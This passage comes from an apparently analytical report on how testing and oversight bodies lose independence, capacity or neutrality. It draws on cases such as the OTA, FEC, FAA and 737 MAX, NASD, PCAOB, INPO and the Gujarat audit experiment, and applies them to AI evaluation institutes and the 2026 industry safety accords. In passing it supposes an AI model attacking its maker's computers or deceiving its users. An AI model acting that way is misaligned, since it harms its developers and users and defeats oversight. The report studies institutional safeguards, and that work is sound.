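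Congress can also slow interference without changing the president's power to remove officials. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes that would require a member of the minority party to agree. The last two can leave an agency unable to act, since a president could refuse to fill empty seats.

### When control is legitimate

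The majority in *Slaughter* also made a democratic argument. Roberts wrote that the President's power to remove officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Smith's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) defends the decision on similar grounds. The argument is strong when applied to AI, because a testing institute's report could delay a product worth billions or expose a weakness in a military system, and voters cannot dismiss a tester who gets it wrong.

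Insulated experts do get things wrong. Atomic Energy Commission officials tried to withhold discouraging reactor test results even from Congress. Martin points out that in 1953 it was reasonable to ask why so many users had failed to notice that AD-X2 did nothing. Moe's work also gives reason for doubt, because protections written into an agency's design often preserve the policy of whichever groups won the original fight.

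These are good reasons for elected leaders to choose an institute's subjects, budget and director. They don't justify changing a result, because voters need honest results to judge those leaders. Telling an institute to stop studying bias and concentrate on cyberattacks is democratic control, even if it is a bad decision, but having it rerun one company's test until the company passes is not.

Many cases will fall between these two, because politicians who dislike a result usually say they object to the method. Matsumoto promised at his confirmation hearing that career staff would approve any change to the bureau's data or methods, and that the bureau would announce any change beforehand with the supporting research. This standard is useful because a forecaster can check whether an AI institute follows such a rule without guessing anyone's motives.

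### What politicization does to the work

The best-known evidence on performance is Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), which used the grades, from 0 to 100, that the White House budget office gave hundreds of federal programs under President George W. Bush. Programs whose bureau chiefs were political appointees got systematically lower grades than programs under career civil servants. Career chiefs had usually worked in the bureau before and stayed longer, and both were associated with better grades. Appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the grades.

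The grades came from Bush's own budget office, which had little reason to favor career officials, so the finding is more convincing. But presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble, which would produce some of the same gap. Because the grades measured management, the study is evidence that a politically run institute would work less well, but it doesn't measure how often appointees alter findings.

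Some staff also leave when the government changes. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) examined federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011. Senior career employees left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. A new government can therefore change some of an institution's senior staff without dismissing anybody. Experts who left an AI institute would have unusually good offers elsewhere.

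Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of the loss of trust after McEntarfer's dismissal. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy. The index rose by about 50 percent between the week before the firing and the week after. Because there was other news, including a Federal Reserve governor's resignation on the same day, they attributed only about a fifth of the rise to the firing. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects production, they estimated a loss of about $20 billion in output, or roughly $25 for every dollar of the bureau's budget.

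That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A different method of separating the effect of the firing from that of other news gives about $73 billion. Groshen, one of the paper's four authors, used to run the bureau, and McEntarfer commented on a draft. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the dollar figure does not carry over to AI testing.

### Triggers and early signs

All three takeovers followed an unwelcome finding, whether of a failed product, rising inflation or weak hiring. But unwelcome findings are common and rarely lead to a takeover. By Bloom and colleagues' count, the August 2025 job revisions were the 28th largest, up or down, among 482 monthly releases since 1985. No commissioner lost the job over any of the 27 larger ones. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed a new commissioner on the afternoon of the day the bureau published big downward revisions.

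A government seems more likely to act against an institution over a finding if it already distrusts that institution, and such distrust is more likely after a change of government. Weeks moved against Astin about two months into a new administration, and Trump described McEntarfer as a Biden appointee. A change of government isn't necessary, though. Kirchner had been in office for more than three years when his government replaced Bevacqua, and the approaching election probably mattered more in that case.

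*Sudden public attention* is the other trigger. Few politicians care about a technical report that gets little attention. AD-X2 became a national issue because the Post Office acted on the bureau's tests, and the inflation and jobs figures were front-page news every month. The risk of political control over an AI institute should therefore rise sharply the first time one of its results delays a famous product or follows a major accident.

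An invented example shows how the triggers combine. Suppose an institute publishes 12 critical findings a year, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of provoking an attempt to remove the director under a friendly government and a 3 percent chance under a hostile one. The yearly risk is then about 6 percent (1 − 0.995^12) under the friendly government and about 31 percent (1 − 0.97^12) under the hostile one. An institute that publishes nothing critical would face no risk of this kind, so a long period without conflict may only mean that the staff have learned not to publish critical findings.

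The earliest warning is often a smaller intervention. Weeks had the mail order suspended before he tried to remove Astin. Moreno asked for INDEC's data the year before Bevacqua's removal. The Trump administration disbanded advisory boards that had counseled the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data before it fired McEntarfer. Such steps may often lead no further, but recording them in the log takes little effort.

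At an AI institute, the equivalent might be a minister's office asking for raw results on one company's model, or an outside scientific panel being quietly disbanded. A new approval step before publication would be more serious, as would a director's post that stays vacant for more than six months, though that threshold is an assumption. Officials' language is also worth logging. When officials move from disputing a result to accusing the staff of political bias, they are preparing a reason to replace people, and the forecaster should raise the estimated chance that the appointments or publication score will fall within the next year or two.

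## How bodies lose the capacity to do their work

A government that takes control of an institution's staff or findings usually has to defend the move in public. Letting the institution lose capacity is easier, because its name and legal duties stay the same and a minister can truthfully say so.

A testing body needs money, people with authority to decide, staff who understand the subject, and access to what it inspects. Losing just one of these can leave it unable to do its work, even though its independence score may not change.

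### Money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes legal protections that no AI institute has. OTA's board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, could subpoena documents, and executive agencies had to give the office information when it asked. Over 23 years it produced about 750 reports and other papers.

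Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government. They gave the Office of Technology Assessment $3.6 million to shut down, and it closed on September 29, 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that established the office, so it is still legally authorized.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved very little. Its 1995 budget was $21.3 million, about twice what the American AI center could get for 2026, and the Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving "largely symbolic". Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the office, said that other agencies did "very much the same thing", but admitted that it had done a good job. Other critics complained that its reports often arrived after Congress had already decided. Some Republicans also resented that it had questioned President Reagan's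 missile defense plan. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), former staff member Granger Morgan says this highly visible work was part of what got the office into trouble.

Budget figures would have given a forecaster almost no warning. The office's funding peaked in cash terms in its last full year, when it was only about 5 percent below its 1992 high after inflation. A Senate subcommittee chairman claimed as early as 1979 that the office duplicated other agencies' work, but it lasted another 16 years, so that warning was a poor guide to timing.

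Attempts to revive the office have all failed. The House voted $6.0 million for it in 2019, less than a fifth of its 1995 budget adjusted for inflation, but the final law left the money out. Duffany reports that a bill to update the office had 51 co-sponsors in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after that. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again.

Congress has slowly rebuilt some of its capacity for technology assessment inside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO ran a pilot study in 2002, produced 16 technology assessments by 2019 and opened a dedicated office that year. By September 2025 it had published close to 40 more. But the agencies that were supposed to absorb the work had been shrinking. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reports that Congress had cut the GAO by 41 percent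 since 1985 and its own research service by 29 percent. In 2025 the House considered a bill that would have cut the GAO's budget by about half. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) proposes writing the GAO's technology office into law, 31 years after Congress closed the original.

### Decision-makers

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces American campaign finance law. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions need four votes. In early 2025 two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. When the second resignation took effect at the end of April, three members remained, too few to make those decisions.

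A third Republican left the FEC in October 2025, leaving two commissioners, both Democrats. Without a quorum, commissioners can still handle about 20 kinds of routine business, such as approving contracts, but only if members of more than one party agree. The departure therefore blocked even this routine business. The FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) calls the situation unprecedented.

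In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026), the commission's chair explains that without a quorum, the commission cannot settle enforcement cases, write rules or give formal legal advice. Staff still review campaign reports, accept complaints and run training, so someone looking at the commission's website would notice little change.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had 161 enforcement cases pending in April 2025, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New FEC Chair*, and 190 that December, according to NOTUS's *The FEC’s Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) puts the backlog at more than 300 in December 2026, though the counts may not cover exactly the same matters. Roughly a third of the cases in that last count were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, so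 some of the lost enforcement may be permanent.

Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on February 11, 2026. The Senate has taken a median of 91 days to confirm an FEC nominee over the past 25 years, according to NOTUS, but the full Senate was not due to vote on these two until December 7, 299 days after their nomination. The commission polices the campaigns of the politicians who fill its seats, so they probably have little reason to fill them quickly.

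The first sign that the Federal Election Commission might lose the capacity to do its work was visible years in advance. Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2023) lists the six commissioners in office in January 2023 and the end dates of their terms. Five of the six terms would be over by the end of April 2025, and one of those, Weintraub's, had ended in 2007. Commissioners may stay on after their terms expire, so the commission kept working, but it depended on people who could leave at any time and on a president and Senate that were slow to replace them.

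The commission's record also shows that base rates can mislead. It kept its quorum for more than 30 years, then lost it in 2008, 2019, 2020 and 2025. A forecaster in 2007 would have had no earlier loss to count.

An institute with a single director cannot lose a quorum, but it can stall if the post is vacant and the acting head lacks the authority or courage to sign an access agreement or publish a difficult report.

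### Expertise

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs are safe, and it has long let approved engineers at the manufacturers do some of the checking. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they reported to it. A 2005 rule allowed the FAA to authorize a unit inside a company instead, and the company's managers chose its members. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 people, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

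The Boeing 737 MAX had flight software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally meant it for rare high-speed maneuvers, but during flight testing in 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off, and this happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

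A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had initially delegated about a third of the plane's certification plans to Boeing, and nearly nine in ten by late 2016. The House Transportation Committee's report of September 2020 blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents from the unit that did the delegated certification work said they had perceived undue pressure.

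Delegation helps explain why the FAA was in no position to object to MCAS, but it doesn't fully explain the crashes, because the agency's engineers might have approved the system even with full information. Engineers learn a new technology largely by checking it. When the company does the checking, the agency's engineers become less able to tell which parts are unusual enough to check themselves, so delegating the next part looks reasonable. The first sign of lost capacity is therefore a rising share of delegated work, especially within a single project.

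### When delegation is efficient

The FAA could not simply have done all the work itself. Its acting head told Congress in March 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Commercial flying also became far safer during the decades when the agency relied on manufacturers' engineers. An AI institute with 100 testers would also have good reason to let developers run routine tests.

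Delegation can be efficient, but it hollows out a public body that can no longer do the work itself or does too little of it to catch mistakes. Suppose a developer runs 200 tests and misreports 20 of them. If the institute reruns a random tenth of the tests, it has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one misreported result. If it has nobody who can run the tests, or no access to the model, the chance is zero, even though the division of labor on paper is the same.

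It also matters whether the company has to report later changes. Permission to test a mild version of MCAS should not have covered a much stronger one. An AI institute would face the same problem if a developer ran the agreed tests in March, retrained the model in April and released it in May, relying on the March results.

Finally, a public body that delegates work should be able to take it back. In November 2019 the FAA took over the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX, which it had let Boeing handle. It could do this because it still had inspectors who knew how.

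### Who leaves, and when

Studies of federal staff suggest that politics drives out some experts, though fewer than people might expect. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, an earlier version of their turnover study, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) estimated that political factors raised departures among senior career staff by 30.9 percent in some agencies during a president's first three years. Assuming that 10 percent of senior staff would normally leave each year, the increase would raise that rate to about 13 percent. After three years, 66 of every 100 would remain instead of 73.

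In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu used records from 1997 to 2019 and found a political cycle among political appointees but none in the civil service. The two results are compatible if the effect is limited to senior people in agencies that disagree with the president, since a study that averages over the whole workforce could easily miss it. An AI institute is small and made up largely of specialists, so the estimate for senior staff is probably more relevant.

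Deliberate staff cuts can have a much larger effect. The FEC's inspector general counted 52 actual or expected departures in the 15 months to December 2025, or about 42 a year, compared with an average of 24 a year before. Fifteen of the 52 took part in the government's deferred resignation program. Thirty were in the top three pay levels, and the 52 had a combined 811 years of experience, an average of almost 16. Before the commission lost its quorum, the inspector general had warned that the commission could lose more than half its staff by the 2028 election, as Shaw (2024) describes in *The OIG Report*.

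Another problem for AI institutes is that their staff can earn far more elsewhere. In 2025 ordinary US federal salaries were capped at $195,200. The British institute, which adds a special allowance to civil service pay, advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, worth roughly the same. Anthropic advertised safety research posts in San Francisco at more than $300,000, before any shares. Leading AI companies have grown much richer since, so the gap has probably not closed.

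Some people accept the lower salary because they believe in the work or want experience that few other employers offer. The British institute has recruited well on those terms. But these recruits may stay for only two or three years, and the institute can then keep its headcount while losing the people who remember why its tests were designed as they were. Forecasters can track the share of technical staff with at least two years at the institute, which will usually fall before headcount does.

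### Access to what must be inspected

Most inspectors can count on access to what they inspect. An aircraft maker has to show the FAA its design before it can sell the plane, and campaigns must file their accounts with the election commission. AI evaluators mostly depend on developers' consent, so even a well-funded institute with excellent staff can have nothing to test. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, had strong legal rights to information but no money to use them.

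Even while an access agreement remains in force, access can come too late for thorough testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier testers. Rushed testers find fewer problems, and a careless reader will mistake the shorter list for evidence that the model is safer.

A developer can also give testers a model with its safeguards still on, which limits what they can learn about misuse, or an early version that is less capable than the product. The institute may also get no model at all, as happened to the British institute for 17 days in 2026.

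The number of models an institute reports testing before release can be much higher than the number it tested properly. Suppose developers release 12 major models in a year and the institute sees 10 of them beforehand. It gets at least ten working days with 6 of those, and 4 of the 6 come without safeguards. The institute can truthfully announce that it tested 10 of 12 models before release, but it tested only 4 properly. The access indicator would be 1 whether it had tested 10 models properly or only 4.

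The first sign is likely to be a fall in the number of working days between testers getting access to a model and its release. The yearly record should therefore include the median number of days and which version of the model the testers received. Both are often confidential. If an institute used to publish them and stops, the record should note that too.

### What makes hollowing out more likely

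Bodies are most likely to lose capacity when removing it takes little effort and attracts little notice. Closing the technology office required a vote on a spending bill, but leaving an FEC seat empty required no action. A developer can give testers five days instead of twenty without announcing it. Of the four losses, loss of access is the easiest to impose without outsiders noticing.

A body is also at risk if few people would miss it. The technology office served mainly congressional committees, and its defenders in 1995 could not point to many voters who relied on it. AI institutes have a similar weakness. Much of their best work is finding flaws that companies fix privately before release, so the people it protects never hear about it.

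Hiring freezes are especially hard on young institutes with high turnover. A hypothetical institute with 100 testers that loses a quarter of them each year would have about 65 after an 18-month freeze, even with no dismissals. The FEC faced a freeze in 2025, when its departures rose while a government-wide freeze covered most of the year.

Politicians have a respectable reason to cut a body when it has a rival. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes Senate Republicans' argument that Congress's research service could take over many of the technology office's duties. Some American officials already think that CAISSI's work overlaps with the classified testing process that Trump ordered in June 2026. A forecaster who hears that a rival could take over a body's work should check whether the rival has received the staff and money to do it. After 1995, requests to the National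 Academies, another proposed substitute, doubled for one Congress and then fell back to their usual level.

### How long recovery takes

| Body | What it lost | What has come back |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Its entire budget, 1995 | Nothing under its own name in 31 years; a substitute office opened after 24 |
| Federal Election Commission, 2019–2020 | Its quorum, for about 14 months in two spells | A quorum in December 2020, and most of the backlog cleared during 2021 |
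| Federal Election Commission, from 2025 | Its quorum and many senior staff | No quorum after 19 months, with a Senate vote due on December 7, 2026 |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Independent knowledge of parts of Boeing's design | A reform law in 2020; Boeing regained limited sign-off on new planes in September 2025 |
| British AI Security Institute | Early access to some models, 2026 | Access after 17 days |

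Restoring a quorum took months, and clearing the backlog took longer. After the 2019 and 2020 lapses, more than 450 cases were waiting. Broussard, who then became chair, told Campaigns & Elections that commissioners cleared 60 percent of them in a year, which would have left about 180. The present recovery will probably be harder because many of the people who know the cases have left.

The FAA's recovery is hard to date because outsiders can't easily observe its expertise. Congress strengthened the agency's control over company units in December 2020, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA responded by capping Boeing's production. It returned some sign-off authority to Boeing nearly six years after withdrawing it, but that decision reflects the agency's confidence in Boeing more than its own expertise.

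Access to models can be the quickest capacity to recover, because a developer can restore it in an afternoon if the institute still has its testers. If they have left, the institute has to recruit first. Models released during the gap have already been in public use untested, while newer ones are waiting to be tested.

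## How bodies come to depend on the industry they check

A testing body with enough money, good staff and early access to models can still be in a weak position if it gets all of them from the companies it checks. The companies can then influence its work without anyone changing its mandate or cutting its budget.

### Dependence and capture

Fees are the easiest form of dependence to see. If a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and can hire somebody else next year, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that takes no money may still need data and access to unreleased models that only the developer can supply. Its staff may have worked for the developer, or may hope to. When most experts on a technology work in the industry, outsiders tend to learn from the industry which risks are normal, a problem the FAA had with Boeing's flight software.

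Capture is a stronger claim than dependence, since a dependent body can still do honest work. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives the classic reason to expect capture. Regulators can keep out new competitors or keep prices high, so companies will spend money and effort to win them over. Suppose a rule costs each of 10 million customers $5 a year and ten companies share the $50 million. Each company gains $5 million a year and will lobby hard for the rule, while hardly any customer will fight over $5. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads.

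Nearly every rule benefits some company, though, so Stigler's theory makes it easy to see capture everywhere. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for much more evidence. In their view, anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The evidence should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move and plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" only if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. In the weak form, the regulation still does some good.

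By that standard, the earlier example of an evaluator that drops a test its clients keep failing is only suspicious, because the test might have been flawed. Emails in which the clients pressed for the change would be much stronger evidence of capture. Forecasters will rarely see such emails, but they can track dependence through contracts and accounts, so it makes sense to record dependence every year and keep the word "capture" for cases that meet the full standard.

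### Brokers policing brokers

The Maloney Act of 1938 let American securities dealers form associations to police themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was too small to supervise thousands of firms. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

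In 1971 NASD opened Nasdaq, an electronic market on which dealers quoted the prices at which they would buy and sell shares. NASD now both ran a market and policed the dealers who profited from it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz looked at 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but in 70 of the stocks dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, so the gap between the buying and selling price was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, when a gap of one eighth would have cost $125. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the biggest stocks almost immediately stopped avoiding odd eighths.

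The SEC censured NASD in August 1996, finding that NASD had known about the pricing convention but failed to investigate it properly, and that dealers had too much influence over its discipline. Meanwhile, NASD had energetically pursued small firms whose customers traded quickly at the dealers' expense. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and it separated its regulatory arm from the market. This case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the public had a clear interest in competitive prices, NASD was lenient with the dealers, and the dealers had pressed for leniency.

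In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The body has existed in some form for almost 90 years, but it needed rescuing after 58. Two academics exposed the problem using public price data, and no equivalent data exist for unreleased AI models.

### Accountants reviewing accountants

American accounting firms set up the Public Oversight Board in 1977, when Congress was considering regulating them. The firms reviewed one another's work, and the board, made up of distinguished outsiders, oversaw the reviews. The firms paid for the board through their professional institute.

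In 2000 the SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to check whether auditors owned shares in companies they audited, after investigators had found thousands of violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which funded the board, told it that it would not pay for the work. Until then, a researcher might have rated the board as fairly independent, since it had a charter, a staff and respected members. Its dependence only became obvious when it tried to do something its funders disliked.

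A few weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Deloitte published a clean peer review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The SEC's chairman then announced plans for a new oversight body without consulting the Public Oversight Board, which oversaw the peer reviews, and the board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. That July Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms itself. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so the firms it inspects can't refuse to fund an unwelcome inquiry.

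Even with the compulsory fee, the board still depended on the industry through its staff. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and others at the board later leaked more. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty the next year.

In 2025 House Republicans voted to close the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. A new SEC chairman then had the board's head, Erica Williams, step down. This history fits Maggetti's suggestion that pressures from politicians and industry partly offset each other, because Congress freed audit oversight from the firms by giving power over it to whoever controls the SEC.

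### Chemical companies without penalties

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practices that members had to adopt. The association relied mainly on members' own accounts of their progress.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in 2000 with data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic emissions by how harmful the chemicals were and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size and type. Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Dirtier firms had also been more likely to join, so some may have joined to deflect scrutiny. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program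 and estimated that membership raised pollution by about 16 percent.

The same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and kills its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbors. AI developers might similarly use a voluntary code to prevent incidents that embarrass them, such as a model attacking its maker's computers, and do less about harms to other people.

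### Nuclear operators and their shared risk

The strongest case for self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experts on loan from other utilities, examine each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at private meetings.

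Joseph Rees explained why this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Utilities expected another serious accident anywhere to turn the public against all of them, so the well-run companies had reason to press the badly run ones to improve. The law also requires every reactor owner to contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is currently more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's grades in setting premiums.

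INPO also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it. For years INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988. Peer pressure forced them out only after the government had closed the plant.

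Outsiders can't judge INPO very well because its reports are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep its copies from the public. Both INPO and the NRC failed to notice that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002. American plants did become more reliable after 1979, but the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed.

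### Does it matter who pays?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team remeasure some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

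Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from random assignment or rechecking. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its users. Still, randomized tests of institutional designs are rare, and the effect was very large.

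Credit ratings can rise when only the payer changes. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of several hundred corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would have the most effect. The ratings probably also became less useful to investors, though higher ratings alone don't prove that they were wrong.

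Fees can also affect a regulator through the conditions that come with them. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and the fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the program's cost. A company can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines.

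Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion. A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Fees also paid for more reviewers, and patients got useful drugs sooner, so the system may still have been worthwhile. For an AI tester, the equivalent term to watch would be a thirty-day review window.

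Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, is a more reassuring example. Insurers financed it from 1894 because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring, which gave them a strong reason to want strict tests. Within about a generation, manufacturers' fees had replaced the insurers' money. The organization set up a for-profit testing company in 2012, and in April 2024 that company, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The share sale raised about $950 million for its nonprofit parent, which kept control.

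UL's mandate would be coded "kept" for most of its 130 years, even though its source of funding changed completely. Manufacturers paid for the tests, but insurers, retailers and building inspectors wanted the label, and a label on dangerous goods would have been of little use to them. AI evaluators have no such outside users yet, although insurers or large corporate customers could fill that role.

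### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), officials had not decided how to fund it or what the SEC's role would be. Demis Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for the body's experts and computing power.

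The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to credit ratings that issuers pay for, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating standard-writing, shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, and companies would pay for the equipment, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. The article also raises a danger that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every leading model would be a major target for spies, and protecting it could turn it into an arm of the intelligence agencies.

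After the draft order stalled, the companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its tentative name and a planned launch by early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that breaks the rules.

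A private AI body with no agency above it would be like FINRA without the SEC, and the SEC was the part that worked in 1996. FINRA can threaten expulsion because brokers generally have to belong to it to do business with the public. Even so, in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the decision. No law would require AI companies to join the private body, and no agency would review its decisions.

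Stigler's theory also suggests that three leading developers could write rules that smaller rivals find expensive to meet. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea of a standards body run by these developers, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). A competitor who feared such rules might give that advice, but so might one who wanted less oversight. A forecaster could learn more by checking whether the body's first rules bind its founders as tightly as everyone else.

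### The Joint Commitment

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks it calls for:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
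- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the accord contains none. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

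On December 3 the companies and the White House agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The companies only "aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

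The accord is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s because it includes outside auditors from the start. But each company will choose its own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

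The companies could copy the Gujarat design fairly cheaply. Each would pay into a common fund, someone else would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. The main obstacle is that few organizations can do this work. If there were only five, and three had ties to a given developer, only two would be left for random assignment.

### Nonprofit evaluators and consortia

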